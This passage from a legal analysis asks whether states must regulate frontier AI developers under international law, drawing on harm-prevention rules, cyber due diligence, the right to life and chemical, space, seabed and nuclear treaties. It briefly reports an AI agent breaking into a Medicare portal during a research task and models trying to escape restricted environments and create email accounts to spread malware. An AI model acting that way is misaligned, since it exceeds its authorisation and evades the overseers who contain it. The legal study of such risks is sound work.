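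A claimant could respond that Article 2 defines harm as harm to persons, property or the environment, without specifying how it must reach them. The Commission also decided not to list hazardous activities, partly because fast-moving technology would soon make any list out of date. The stockpile example may also help the claimant. A criminal who uses a chatbot to plan an attack resembles the army that fires the weapons, since the harm depends on a later human decision. An agent that breaks into a server without being told to is closer to the accidental explosion. On this reading, the articles might cover a loss of control over AI but not its misuse. The reading rests only on an analogy, though, and the requirement of a "physical quality" counts against it.

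Causation may also be harder to trace with AI than with the hazardous activities the Commission considered. The Commission thought that operators of those activities had all the more reason to take every necessary step against harm because people could increasingly trace the physical chain from an activity to its effects. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), which looks at what AI law could borrow from other systems of liability for cross-border harm, describes current AI systems as black-boxed, diffuse and distributed, and finds structural limits to such borrowing.

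If the 2001 articles do not cover software, a claimant can still rely on customary law. Article 18 preserves states' other obligations, and the duty in *Corfu Channel* concerned the rights of other states, not a particular kind of damage. But the claimant would lose the detailed rules on authorisation and notification, and would face an unresolved dispute among states about computer networks.

### Due diligence in cyberspace

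In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, agreed on norms for state conduct in cyberspace. Under norm 13(c), states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts committed through information technology. The experts called the norms voluntary. In 2021 a later group explained that a state which learns of such an act should take reasonable and feasible steps against it, but is not expected to monitor all network activity on its territory.

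The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) treats due diligence as binding. Its Rule 6 requires a state to exercise due diligence in not allowing its territory to serve as a base for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for those states. The manual has no official authority because it is a restatement of the law by independent experts, convened by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia.

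Governments disagree about whether they have a binding duty of due diligence. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Finland and Japan are among those that accept one, and the African Union and the European Union took a similar view in common positions in 2024. The United States said in 2021 that it had not identified the state practice, or the belief among states that they are legally bound, that would make due diligence a general obligation of international law. Britain, Israel and New Zealand have also expressed doubts. Australia, which would have been the obvious claimant in the Medicare case, wrote in its published position only that a state "should" take reasonable steps when it knows of a wrongful act and is able to end it.

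Governments that accept the duty regard it as a general rule about the use of territory, and see no reason to exempt computers. Sceptical governments think that such duties arise field by field, through state practice. They also argue that the UN experts would not have adopted a voluntary norm if a binding one already existed. This argument isn't very strong, because diplomats often repeat binding rules in voluntary texts. But the sceptics include the United States, where most frontier developers are based. It has no veto over customary law, though a state that objects clearly and consistently while a rule is forming (a "persistent objector") can avoid being bound by it.

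According to Just Security's article on AI agents, international law "arguably" obliges states to exercise care when they allow companies to develop and deploy agents on their territory. The article classes the UN norms as voluntary. The duty it describes would cover malfunctions as well as misuse, and would protect companies and individuals abroad as well as governments.

Most governments and experts who accept due diligence in cyberspace understand it more narrowly. Under norm 13(c) and the Tallinn rules, a state has to react once it knows, or in the Tallinn experts' view should know, of a harmful operation. If the US government learned that an American company's agent was inside a foreign hospital's network, it would have to make the company stop. This duty does not require the state to license the company beforehand, and the Tallinn experts rejected a general duty to take preventive measures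 against operations that nobody has yet planned. Norm 13(c) also refers to internationally wrongful acts, which a private company normally cannot commit. The Tallinn experts avoided this problem by asking whether the operation would have been unlawful if the state had carried it out itself.

To establish a duty to regulate, a claimant would therefore have to argue that the duty in environmental law to make rules in advance also applies to the subject matter of cyber law. No international court has accepted this. One could, because both fields rest on much the same duty of states not to let their territory be a source of harm, but it would be extending the law.

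### Foreseeable and uncertain risks

The Commission's test of foreseeability is fairly favourable to claimants. Under its final commentary, a risk is foreseeable if a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known of it at the time, even if the people in charge were confident. Article 2 covers both a high probability of significant harm and "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". For the latter, the Commission had in mind ultra-hazardous activities, which rarely cause harm but cause grave harm when they do.

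Governments have had other warnings about break-ins by AI agents besides the Medicare incident. *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?* (Lee, 2026) mentions that leading developers described several incidents in July 2026 in which models tried to escape restricted environments, access external systems or create email accounts to distribute malicious software. Justice ministry officials could have read the same disclosures.

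Whether AI could kill most people or escape human control for good is much less certain, and the evidence is largely expert opinion. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They acknowledge that there is no scientific consensus. *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, a September 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Governments have sometimes acknowledged the danger. In its 2023 plan for AI research, the US government listed existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) among the long-term risks that remain.

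Also in September 2026, Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that technology leaders' warnings about the dangers of AI make international legal efforts to regulate it urgent. Harold Koh is a former legal adviser to the US State Department. A claimant could also use such warnings as evidence that the harm was foreseeable, since public statements by company leaders that their product is dangerous give their home state notice of the risk.

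The defending state would reply that these are opinions from people with an interest in making their products sound powerful, and it could cite researchers who expect much slower progress. Opinions are still relevant, since the law requires only a risk, but a court would find it hard to decide how much risk they prove. The Medicare break-in is well documented but did little known damage. A finding that AI could cause human extinction would rest on estimates that vary enormously. A claimant would probably do best to rely on the danger of an attack on hospitals, power supplies or water, because the harm would be serious and the danger follows fairly directly from incidents that have already happened.

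Even a state that accepted the first three premises could dispute what it has to do. Under Article 10, states consulting about preventive measures should weigh factors such as the activity's benefits to the state of origin, the costs of prevention and whether the activity could be carried out elsewhere. The United States could argue that AI brings great benefits and that strict rules would only drive developers to a country with weaker ones. These factors would be more useful for defending lenient rules than for defending the absence of any rules, because the articles separately require legislation and monitoring.

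### The argument from the right to life

Druzin and colleagues, who teach law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, ask what states must do about the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity. Their argument largely avoids the disputes over physical consequences and cyberspace, because the right to life protects people from deadly threats of any kind. It depends on these premises:

1. Precaution is a general principle of international law, not a rule of environmental law alone.
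2. It obliges states to act against uncertain dangers and does not merely allow them to.
3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from deadly threats, including uncertain ones that private companies create.
4. This protection extends to people in other countries.

They conclude that states must regulate AI development, since experts seriously warn that it could threaten human life on a vast scale.

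### Precaution as a general principle

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. Under it, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Small island states had used the same reasoning in the climate negotiations of the early 1990s because they feared that conclusive proof would come too late for them.

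Druzin and colleagues have a good deal of evidence that the precautionary principle has spread. It appears in treaties on climate change, the ozone layer, fish stocks, biodiversity, chemicals and genetically modified organisms. The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety lets governments adopt provisional measures when the science is insufficient, and the EU's General Court has applied the principle to public health and consumer safety. They also argue that the principle was always about protecting people. The 1972 Stockholm Declaration, an early statement of international environmental policy, linked the natural and man-made environment to the right to life.

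Most of the evidence against their view is in their own footnotes. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body found that the precautionary principle still awaited authoritative formulation, at least outside environmental law. A WTO panel wrote in 2006 that lawyers were still debating the principle's status and that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who supports the principle, concluded in 2007 that in general international law it applies only to the environment. In 2011 the Law of the Sea Tribunal's seabed chamber found only "a trend" towards customary status. In 2024 the tribunal went further and advised that states must apply the precautionary approach to greenhouse gas pollution of the sea, but that opinion concerned an environmental matter under a treaty on the oceans.

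This is probably the weakest part of the argument. Many treaties show that states support precaution and are willing to write it into agreements on particular subjects, but they don't show that it binds states on subjects where they have not written it down. One could even argue that states keep writing it down because it would not apply otherwise. Precaution is well established for the environment and, where treaties provide for it, for food and chemicals, but nobody has shown that it already applies to AI as a general rule.

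### A duty to act or a permission

Lawyers also disagree about what the principle does when it applies. On the weakest reading, it only permits a government to regulate before the evidence is complete. This is useful in trade disputes. In a case about asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that governments may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A state that restricted imports of AI products might defend itself on the same ground.

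Druzin and colleagues need a stronger reading of precaution, which they find in the 2011 opinion on seabed mining. The chamber treated precaution as part of due diligence, so a state fails in its duty if it ignores "plausible indications of potential risks". This opinion is their best authority because it does not require precaution to be a free-standing principle. A state that already owes due diligence cannot use gaps in the science as an excuse. But the state must already owe that duty, and governments disagree about whether it does for harm done through software.

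The strongest version of the precautionary principle requires whoever wants to carry out a risky activity to prove it safe. Druzin and colleagues admit that this version lacks sufficient international support, and in *Pulp Mills* the ICJ refused to reverse the burden of proof on the basis of precaution. Druzin and colleagues still think it logical for AI, because developers hold most of the information. They argue that states should not authorise AI products until the potential adverse effects are "fully understood". Taken literally, this would let states approve hardly any frontier models, since nobody fully understands the existing ones.

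The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has written that the precautionary principle threatens to paralyse governments, because regulation and inaction both carry risks. John McGinnis, another American legal scholar, argues that regulators should wait until they know more, because AI's benefits are certain while its existential risk is speculative. Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein himself accepts a narrower "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for disasters to which nobody can assign a probability. They add that the Rio Declaration calls for cost-effective measures, meaning the cheapest way to reach a goal, and does not require the benefits of regulation to exceed its costs.

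The reply answers the claim that precaution does not apply here, but not the worry about costs. Governments protecting the ozone layer could eventually compare the prices of substitute chemicals, but they have no agreed way to measure how much safer an AI licensing system or a pause would make people. Regulation may put lives at risk as well as protect them. Druzin and colleagues themselves note that UNESCO encourages states to use AI to improve health and protect the right to life, and a rule that delayed a medical breakthrough could lead to deaths.

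### Uncertain threats to life

The right to life has a much firmer legal basis than general precaution. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, to which the United States and most other countries are parties, protects it in Article 6. States must refrain from killing and also take steps to protect people from others, including companies. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this duty to natural disasters, so the threat need not come from a human being. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) relies on this body of law to claim that people already have a right to government protection from catastrophic AI harm, but accepts that a failure to protect breaches international law only in some cases.

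The harder question is how certain the threat must be. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection, the European Court asked whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to particular people. A possible AI catastrophe at an unknown date would fail that test. Druzin and colleagues therefore rely on more recent sources. The Human Rights Committee, the UN body that monitors the Covenant, interprets the right to life in General Comment 36. The Comment refers to "reasonably foreseeable threats" and accepts that a state can violate the right even if nobody dies. The European Court has also required states to regulate dangerous activities before any accident happens.

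The Committee adopted General Comment 36 in October 2018 and issued the final text in 2019. It carries weight but does not bind states. The decided cases give less support for such a duty than the general statements do. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people, two years after an expert report had warned the authorities of that danger. In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), officials had received repeated warnings before a mudslide hit the town of Tyrnauz. In both cases, scientists did not dispute that the danger existed.

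Druzin and colleagues also cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which Torres Strait islanders complained about rising seas. As they report, the Human Rights Committee considered threats 10 to 15 years away. But the majority found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to take protective measures. The islanders won on other rights. A state accused of neglecting AI risk could use the decision in its defence if it was taking measures.

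These authorities support a duty to investigate a grave and credible danger and to have some law that deals with it, but not clearly a duty to act as if the worst forecasts were true.

### People outside the state's territory

Most people whom an American or Chinese developer might endanger live in other countries. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised in 2017 that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad when the damage comes from activities on its territory or under its control. Under General Comment 36, which expressly mentions companies, states must ensure that activities on their territory respect the right to life of people abroad if the impact on them is direct and reasonably foreseeable. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child followed the Inter-American approach in a climate case in 2021.

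Druzin and colleagues think this principle clearly applies to AI, but other authorities reject the principle itself. In *Duarte Agostinho* (2024), six young people in Portugal brought a climate case against Portugal and 32 other states. The European Court refused to hear the complaint against the other 32, because control over sources of emissions did not give those states jurisdiction over people in Portugal. The judges feared that ruling otherwise would expand states' duties almost without limit. The United States has long maintained that the Covenant protects only people who are both within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. It never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights, the treaty the Inter-American Court was interpreting.

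The limit matters less for a global threat than for a local one. If a model could kill people everywhere, its developer's home state would owe a duty to its own residents, and any rules that protected them would also protect foreigners. A foreign government could not rely on this overlap if the harm fell only on its own hospitals or Medicare portal. The right to life is therefore more useful against a global threat, which is the hardest danger to prove, than against the break-ins that have already happened.

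### Which rules the duty would fix

A court that accepted either argument would still have to decide what the state should have done. The European Court's standard is the most specific that Druzin and colleagues offer. For a dangerous activity, regulations must govern "the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of the activity", and must oblige those in charge to take practical measures to protect people. States also have to assess the risks continuously, investigate deaths and punish those at fault. Within these limits, they can choose their own means.

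Three governments could follow this formula and still pass quite different laws. One might require a licence for any training run that uses more than a set number of computing operations (FLOP). Another might license data centres and let developers train any model they liked, subject to inspections. A third might require independent tests before release and impose heavy liability for accidents. A court would find it hard to fault any of these laws without evidence that the chosen method could not work. A government that relied entirely on companies' voluntary promises would be easier to fault, because the formula calls for compulsory measures.

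Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to later work. This does not defeat their argument, since road safety law also allows many speed limits. But with so much discretion, governments would breach the duty mostly by doing nothing or by adopting rules that are plainly a sham.

### What existing law settles

Existing law clearly allows a state to regulate its frontier developers. No general rule of international law protects a company's freedom to train dangerous models, and good legal authority supports a state that acts on credible but incomplete evidence. A state must also protect people on its territory from deadly dangers it knows about, including those private companies create. If an AI system causes serious environmental damage across a border, for example by disabling the controls of a chemical plant, the customary duty of prevention probably applies too, although the defending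 state would raise the objection about physical consequences.

The law is unsettled on whether a state must regulate developers to protect other countries from harm through software. A court could find such a duty with little new law by treating AI as another hazardous activity. It could also decline to, citing the objections of the United States and others to a due diligence obligation in cyberspace. The incidents of 2026 strengthen the case for a duty by providing better evidence of the danger, but they do not settle whether the duty already exists.

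Even if the duty exists, it is too vague for a minister to apply without further guidance. Customary law does not establish which developers need a licence, which tests a model must pass, how much risk is too much, or how a home state and a host state should divide the work. Article 17 of the 2001 articles requires the state of origin to notify others of an emergency "without delay", but it sets no number of days and does not specify what happens when, as in the Medicare case, the company knows of the incident and its government does not. Lee expects comprehensive global regulation to take years and thinks emergency channels, such as the AI hotline that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026, are perhaps the minimum that states can agree on for now.

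## How other treaties make states regulate private actors

In several other fields, governments have made the duty to regulate more precise by writing it into a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the Outer Space Treaty and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea each oblige states to control private companies. To keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists, the UN Security Council imposed a similar duty by resolution in 2004, without asking each state to agree. An AI treaty could borrow from all four texts, though none fits AI closely.

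### The parts of the clause

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. Its Article VII, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces in full, extends the ban to private people and companies. It is a useful example because it has nearly every component such a clause needs.

The duty applies to "each State Party", whether or not it has a chemical industry. Each party must act, but "in accordance with its constitutional processes", so it can choose between a statute, a decree and a change to its criminal code.

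A party's duties depend on territory and nationality. It must bind everyone on its territory, including foreign companies, and everyone elsewhere under its jurisdiction, such as on ships flying its flag. It must also extend its criminal law to its nationals abroad, but only to "natural persons", meaning human beings. If a German chemist makes nerve gas in a country that has no law against it, Germany must be able to prosecute him. If a German company makes it through a branch there, Germany must be able to prosecute the German managers but does not have to prosecute the company. An AI treaty with the same wording would not oblige a home state to punish an AI company that moved a forbidden training run to a data centre abroad.

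*The conduct covered* is whatever the convention forbids states themselves to do. The convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless somebody has it for a permitted purpose, such as farming or medicine, and in a suitable amount. This breadth caused trouble in the United States, where federal prosecutors used the chemical weapons statute against Carol Anne Bond. She had spread irritant chemicals on the car, letterbox and door handle of her husband's lover, who burned her thumb. In 2014 the Supreme Court decided that the statute did not cover such a local crime.

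A treaty can require states to prohibit, license, supervise or punish private activity, or to do any mix of these. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a prohibition backed by criminal penalties. For the lawful chemical industry, other parts of the convention require licences for plants that make the most dangerous chemicals, and access for international inspectors.

Each party must designate or set up a *national authority*, but Article VII gives it only the role of a contact point. It doesn't have to be independent or have any minimum staff or powers.

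Each party to the Chemical Weapons Convention must *report* the laws and administrative measures it has adopted to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which monitors the convention. It must also identify and declare certain industrial activities and facilities, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. Governments need companies' figures to make these declarations, so they need a law that requires companies to provide them. OPCW (2026) reports that by 31 March 2026, 24 states had declared what they expected their most sensitive facilities to produce that year, and three states had missed the October 2025 deadline. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* records that Britain submitted all its declarations on time.

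### The record of the chemical weapons clause

Most parties were slow to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the late 1990s, the OPCW reviewed the national laws it had received and found only 26 comprehensive enough to implement the convention effectively. Only 18 of these applied to nationals abroad.

According to OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 130 of the 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention (67%) had laws covering all the "initial measures" by 31 July 2025, up from 107 in 2013. These measures are the minimum for a state without a declarable chemical plant, and include prohibitions, penalties, controls on transfers and rules for nationals abroad. Another 36 parties had laws covering some of the measures, and 27 had no law or had not reported one. Every party except Somalia had designated a national authority.

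Twenty-eight years after the convention entered into force, a third of its parties had not fully carried out a clause that hardly any government opposes. The true share could be higher or lower, because governments report on themselves, and when a state does not reply, the OPCW generally keeps its old entry. Only nine of the 27 states without a law answered the 2025 request. Neglect and a lack of staff seem to explain the missing laws more than refusal does, since 25 of the 27 have told the OPCW that they have a draft, although some drafts have been stuck for years. The figures also do not cover whether states enforce the laws they have.

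For an AI treaty, which states passed laws would matter more than how many did. If two thirds of the parties passed laws but the United States did not, the treaty would miss most frontier developers. If only the United States and China passed laws, the treaty would reach most of these developers, at least until some moved elsewhere.

The OPCW's figures on how many parties have updated their laws are more worrying. In November 2019 the parties added new nerve agents to the convention's list of the most dangerous chemicals, including the Novichok type used in the 2018 Salisbury poisoning. The change bound all parties from 7 June 2020. Five years later, the OPCW knew of only 82 parties (43%) that had given it effect in their own law. Some of the 82 did not need to act, because their statutes referred to the convention's list and changed with it. Others had copied the list into a statute or regulation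 and had to amend it.

An AI treaty might have to revise its thresholds every year, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer FLOP. National laws should therefore refer to the treaty's list of thresholds, including later changes. Some constitutions would make this difficult, since a meeting of foreign governments could then change what counts as a crime.

The convention separates lawful from unlawful conduct by its purpose, which works less well for AI. People make sarin deliberately, but the OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal while doing a harmless task, researching medical spending. A ban on developing AI for hostile purposes would not have covered that incident. An AI clause also has to regulate hazardous work that has a good purpose, as space law does.

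### Licensing and liability in space

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, negotiated in the 1960s, was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to reserve space for states, and the United States, which wanted to let companies in. Companies may operate in space, but states bear "international responsibility" for their national space activities, including private ones. The article also requires "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party" for private activities. The treaty summary by UNOOSA, the UN's space office, lists this responsibility separately from the duty to pay for damage.

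Many space lawyers think that Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes a company's conduct in space count as the state's own, which would be a large exception to the normal rules on attribution. On a more cautious reading, the state only has to make sure that companies respect the treaty. Either way, a government may not leave private space flight unregulated. Moriba Jah, a specialist in tracking objects in orbit, takes Article VI to mean that nobody will operate in space without authorisation.

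The treaty does not define the "appropriate" state, and several states may qualify. In January 2018 an Indian rocket carried four tiny satellites into orbit for Swarm Technologies, an American start-up. The US Federal Communications Commission had refused permission because it doubted that anyone could track such small objects reliably. Supervision by the home state later led to a $900,000 penalty, which Swarm agreed to pay, but it did not prevent the launch, because the launch took place in another country.

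Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty makes launching states liable for damage caused by their space objects, and the 1972 Liability Convention sets out the rules. A launching state is one that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. It must pay for damage the object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if it took every precaution. For damage to another state's object in space, the claimant has to prove fault. If there are several launching states, the victim's government can claim the full amount from any of them. Its citizens do not have to sue in foreign courts before it makes a claim.

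The best-known claim concerns Cosmos 954, a Soviet naval surveillance satellite with a small nuclear reactor on board. On 24 January 1978 it broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a large area of the Northwest Territories. Canadian and American teams searched the snow for months. The operation cost Canada about 14 million Canadian dollars, and it claimed roughly 6 million of that from the Soviet Union. In 1981 the Soviet government agreed to pay 3 million without admitting liability.

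The satellite belonged to the Soviet state, so the case tested the rules on liability but not the supervision of companies. Under strict liability, Canada did not have to show that Soviet engineers had been careless, which would have been nearly impossible because the military programme was secret. But Canada still did not receive full or quick payment. It was also debatable whether the cost of finding and removing debris counted as "damage", since the convention covers death, injury, harm to health, and loss of or damage to property.

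The duty of continuing supervision would suit AI well. A developer can give a model new tools, more users or internet access long after releasing it, so one inspection before release would not be enough. An AI treaty would have to be clearer than Article VI by naming the home state, the host state or both as the supervisor.

Strict liability of states is harder to transfer to AI. Governments could trace Cosmos 954 by radar, whereas Australia learned who had entered the Medicare portal only because OpenAI told it. An agent that reads confidential files may cause none of the kinds of damage that the 1972 convention recognises. In 1972 governments mostly accepted liability for their own rockets, but with AI they would be liable for damage caused by private companies, in amounts that nobody can estimate. The United States has passed some of its liability for space damage on to industry by requiring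 licensed launch companies to show that they can pay third-party claims, usually through insurance. A government that had to pay for AI damage abroad would have the same reason to require insurance from AI developers, and a strong reason to inspect them.

### Responsibility to ensure

The deep seabed beyond national waters, which the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea calls the Area, belongs to no state. A company can mine there only if it has a contract with the International Seabed Authority, an intergovernmental body, and is sponsored by a state. Sponsorship must come from the company's state of nationality and, if another state or its nationals effectively control the company, from that state too. States can refuse to sponsor a company, so each sponsor has chosen the role.

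States that sponsor seabed mining companies have a "responsibility to ensure" that those companies follow the rules. Nauru, a Pacific island state of just over 10,000 people, had sponsored one and feared that an accident could cost it far more than it could pay. At Nauru's suggestion, the Seabed Authority asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea what the phrase meant. The tribunal's seabed chamber answered unanimously in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011).

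The chamber said the phrase requires due diligence, so the sponsor must "do the utmost" to make the company comply. It explained that treaties use the word "ensure" because governments think it unreasonable to make a state liable for every violation by a private company, but also find it inadequate to rely only on the rule that private conduct is not attributed to the state.

The chamber defined the duty in more detail than most courts have. A sponsoring state must have both laws and administrative measures, which may include active supervision. It must keep them under review and in force for as long as the company's contract lasts. The standard is stricter for exploitation than for exploration, and may vary between minerals. A sponsor may impose stricter environmental rules than the Seabed Authority's but not weaker ones. Poor sponsors owe the same diligence as rich ones, because the chamber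 wanted to prevent sponsorship "of convenience", similar to flags of convenience in shipping.

The chamber also held that a sponsor does not fulfil its duty merely by signing an agreement with the company. Other states could not hold the sponsor to such an agreement and might never see it, so they could hardly check whether the sponsor had done its job. If an AI treaty adopted this standard, a home state could not comply merely by negotiating even good voluntary safety commitments with its developers, though governments might well try to.

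### What frees the sponsor from liability

A sponsor has to pay under the convention only if it failed in its own duties, damage occurred, and the claimant can prove that the failure caused the damage. The chamber refused to presume the causal link. A sponsor that has taken "all necessary and appropriate measures" to secure compliance owes nothing for damage its company causes, however large.

This defence does not apply to what the chamber called direct obligations, which the sponsoring state owes regardless of what the company does. They include assisting the Seabed Authority and ensuring that victims of pollution can claim compensation in the state's courts.

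The company is separately liable for its own wrongful acts, and if it pays in full, the sponsor owes nothing. But if the company runs out of money, victims may not be fully compensated when the sponsor did everything required, or when it failed in its duty but the failure did not cause the damage. Some governments had argued that the sponsor should cover the remainder. The chamber disagreed and found that customary law does not cover this gap in compensation either. It suggested that the Seabed Authority consider a trust fund.

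Suppose an AI treaty copied these rules, and a developer's AI agent then did $10 billion of damage to foreign hospitals. The developer pays $2 billion and goes bankrupt. If its home state had licensed and inspected it with reasonable care, the hospitals would bear the other $8 billion. If the state had inspected no developers, the hospitals would still bear it unless they could prove that an inspection would have prevented the damage. That would be very hard to prove for a model whose behaviour even its developer cannot fully explain.

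The treaty could reduce the gap by requiring developers to carry insurance or pay into a common fund. It could also directly oblige states to carry out their most important tasks, such as setting up a regulator and passing on incident reports, so that a government could not answer a complaint by saying it had made a good effort overall.

AI has no equivalent of the Seabed Authority, which can refuse a contract to a company that no state sponsors. Developers train models on national territory and don't need permission from an international body. The seabed rules have also had limited testing. When the chamber gave its opinion, the Authority's regulations covered only prospecting and exploration, and the chamber mentioned just two countries with suitable national laws, Germany and the Czech Republic.

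### Legislation by the Security Council

Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council can impose duties on states that have not agreed to them, once it has identified a threat to international peace. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it used this power in Resolution 1373 to make all countries adopt counter-terrorism laws. In 2004, just after investigators exposed the network through which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology, the Council took the same approach to weapons of mass destruction, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540 At a Glance* notes.

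Paragraph 2 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* obliges every state to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or from trying to. Paragraph 3 requires domestic controls over these weapons and related materials. States must account for them, physically protect them, police their borders, control exports and penalize those who break the export rules.

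The Security Council's five permanent members discussed an American draft of the resolution for months before the ten elected members saw it, according to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. In an open debate on 22 April 2004, India and Pakistan were among the states that objected to the Council acting as a legislature for the whole world. The Council adopted the text unanimously six days later. In *Security Council Resolution 1540*, Datan (2005) describes how the project had narrowed into a code of conduct that the permanent members could accept, and points out that the text does not rely on a definition of "terrorist".

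Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* describes reporting as an obligation, but the resolution only "calls upon" states to send a first report within six months. Eleven years later, all but 17 of the 193 UN members had sent one, according to the 1540 Committee's *Review of the implementation of resolution 1540 (2004) for 2015*. However, a state can report without having passed the laws the resolution requires.

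Resolution 1540 has no official figure comparable to the 67% for chemical weapons. The Security Council committee responsible for the resolution keeps a table of legal measures for each state, but its *1540 Matrices* page states that these tables "are not a tool for measuring compliance". The committee has no inspectors. The Council originally set it up for at most two years, but its current mandate runs until 30 November 2032, according to WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal ‘shows Security Council flexibility’* (2022).

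A Security Council resolution on AI modelled on Resolution 1540 would bind every UN member, and the Council can act quickly when its permanent members agree. But the United States and China, home to most frontier developers, can each veto a resolution, and neither is likely to let the Council dictate how it regulates its own industry. They might agree on rules to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, which would follow Resolution 1540 closely. That resolution defines a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", so it mainly covers smugglers and terrorists, and a licensed developer could argue that it falls outside the definition. The controls in paragraph 3 are more useful for AI than this definition. A similar list could require states to make developers protect their models against theft, keep track of copies and get permission before transferring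 models abroad.

### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

People who want strict international rules for AI often compare it with nuclear technology. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. The agency's inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons.

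Critics object that AI is a general technology with countless uses, not a weapon. The political scientist Michael Horowitz compared it in 2018 to electricity and the combustion engine. No government could control electricity the way it controls plutonium, and few governments would want to.

Critics of the nuclear analogy also object that AI involves no physical material that inspectors can measure. A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which only special plants can produce in quantity. A trained model is a file that a thief can copy while leaving the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Supporters of the analogy reply that developers need vast numbers of specialised chips to train a frontier model, and that inspectors can find and count those chips. The critics answer that ordinary businesses use the same chips, and that better algorithms allow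 later developers to match an older model with fewer of them.

Another complaint is that an AI treaty could be unfair and concentrate power. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised five nuclear powers and asked all other countries to do without nuclear weapons. A similar AI treaty could protect the companies and countries that are already ahead. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that restricting powerful AI to a few organisations would create new dangers, and that governments should do more to make society resilient to misuse. Experts also still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of an atomic bombing, whereas the bomb's effects were widely known after 1945.

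The critics are largely right about counting materials and about restricting a technology to a few states. Their objections are much weaker against a duty to regulate, which does not depend on a scarce material. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers a large private industry whose products nearly everyone uses. Even in the nuclear field, the closest model for AI is the rules for power stations. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each party to license nuclear plants, ban unlicensed operation, inspect plants and enforce the rules. It also requires the regulator to be effectively separate from bodies that promote nuclear energy, which would be a sensible rule for governments that hope to profit from AI. Nuclear liability treaties make the operator pay without proof of fault, generally up to a limit, and some add public money above that limit. They therefore partly close the gap that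 the seabed chamber left.

A nuclear plant stays where the regulator licensed it, but once a developer publishes an AI model's weights, anyone can run the model anywhere. A licensing duty can therefore be effective mainly before release.

### A model clause for AI

The author drafted the clause below, and no government has proposed it. It applies to companies abroad, unlike Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The words "as amended" mean that parties need not pass a new statute whenever the treaty's list changes. The annex would define the covered models by FLOP, test results or both.

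The licence and continuous supervision come from space law, and the regulator's independence comes from the rules on nuclear plants. Compensation is a direct obligation, so a government could not avoid it by proving it had been careful, but it could choose between compulsory insurance and a fund. The duty to monitor matters as much as the 72-hour deadline, because a deadline that starts on discovery would not have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to document the Medicare intrusion.

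> Within one year of joining, each Party shall enact, and then enforce, laws that (a) prohibit anyone on its territory, and its nationals and companies anywhere, from training or deploying a model described in the Annex, as amended, without a licence; (b) require licence holders to secure and monitor such models, admit inspectors, and report serious incidents within 72 hours of discovering them; and (c) punish violations and guarantee prompt compensation to victims, including those abroad. Each Party shall maintain an independent authority with the staff and powers to supervise licence holders continuously. The authority shall warn affected states of serious incidents without delay and report annually to the other Parties on licences, inspections and penalties.

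## What proposed AI treaties would require of states

Governments have agreed on one binding AI treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, and researchers and campaigners have drafted several others. The convention lets each party choose how to deal with private companies and has no rules specific to frontier models. The drafts are much stricter, and most would require states to act once a developer uses more than a certain amount of computing power on a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

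### The choice on private companies

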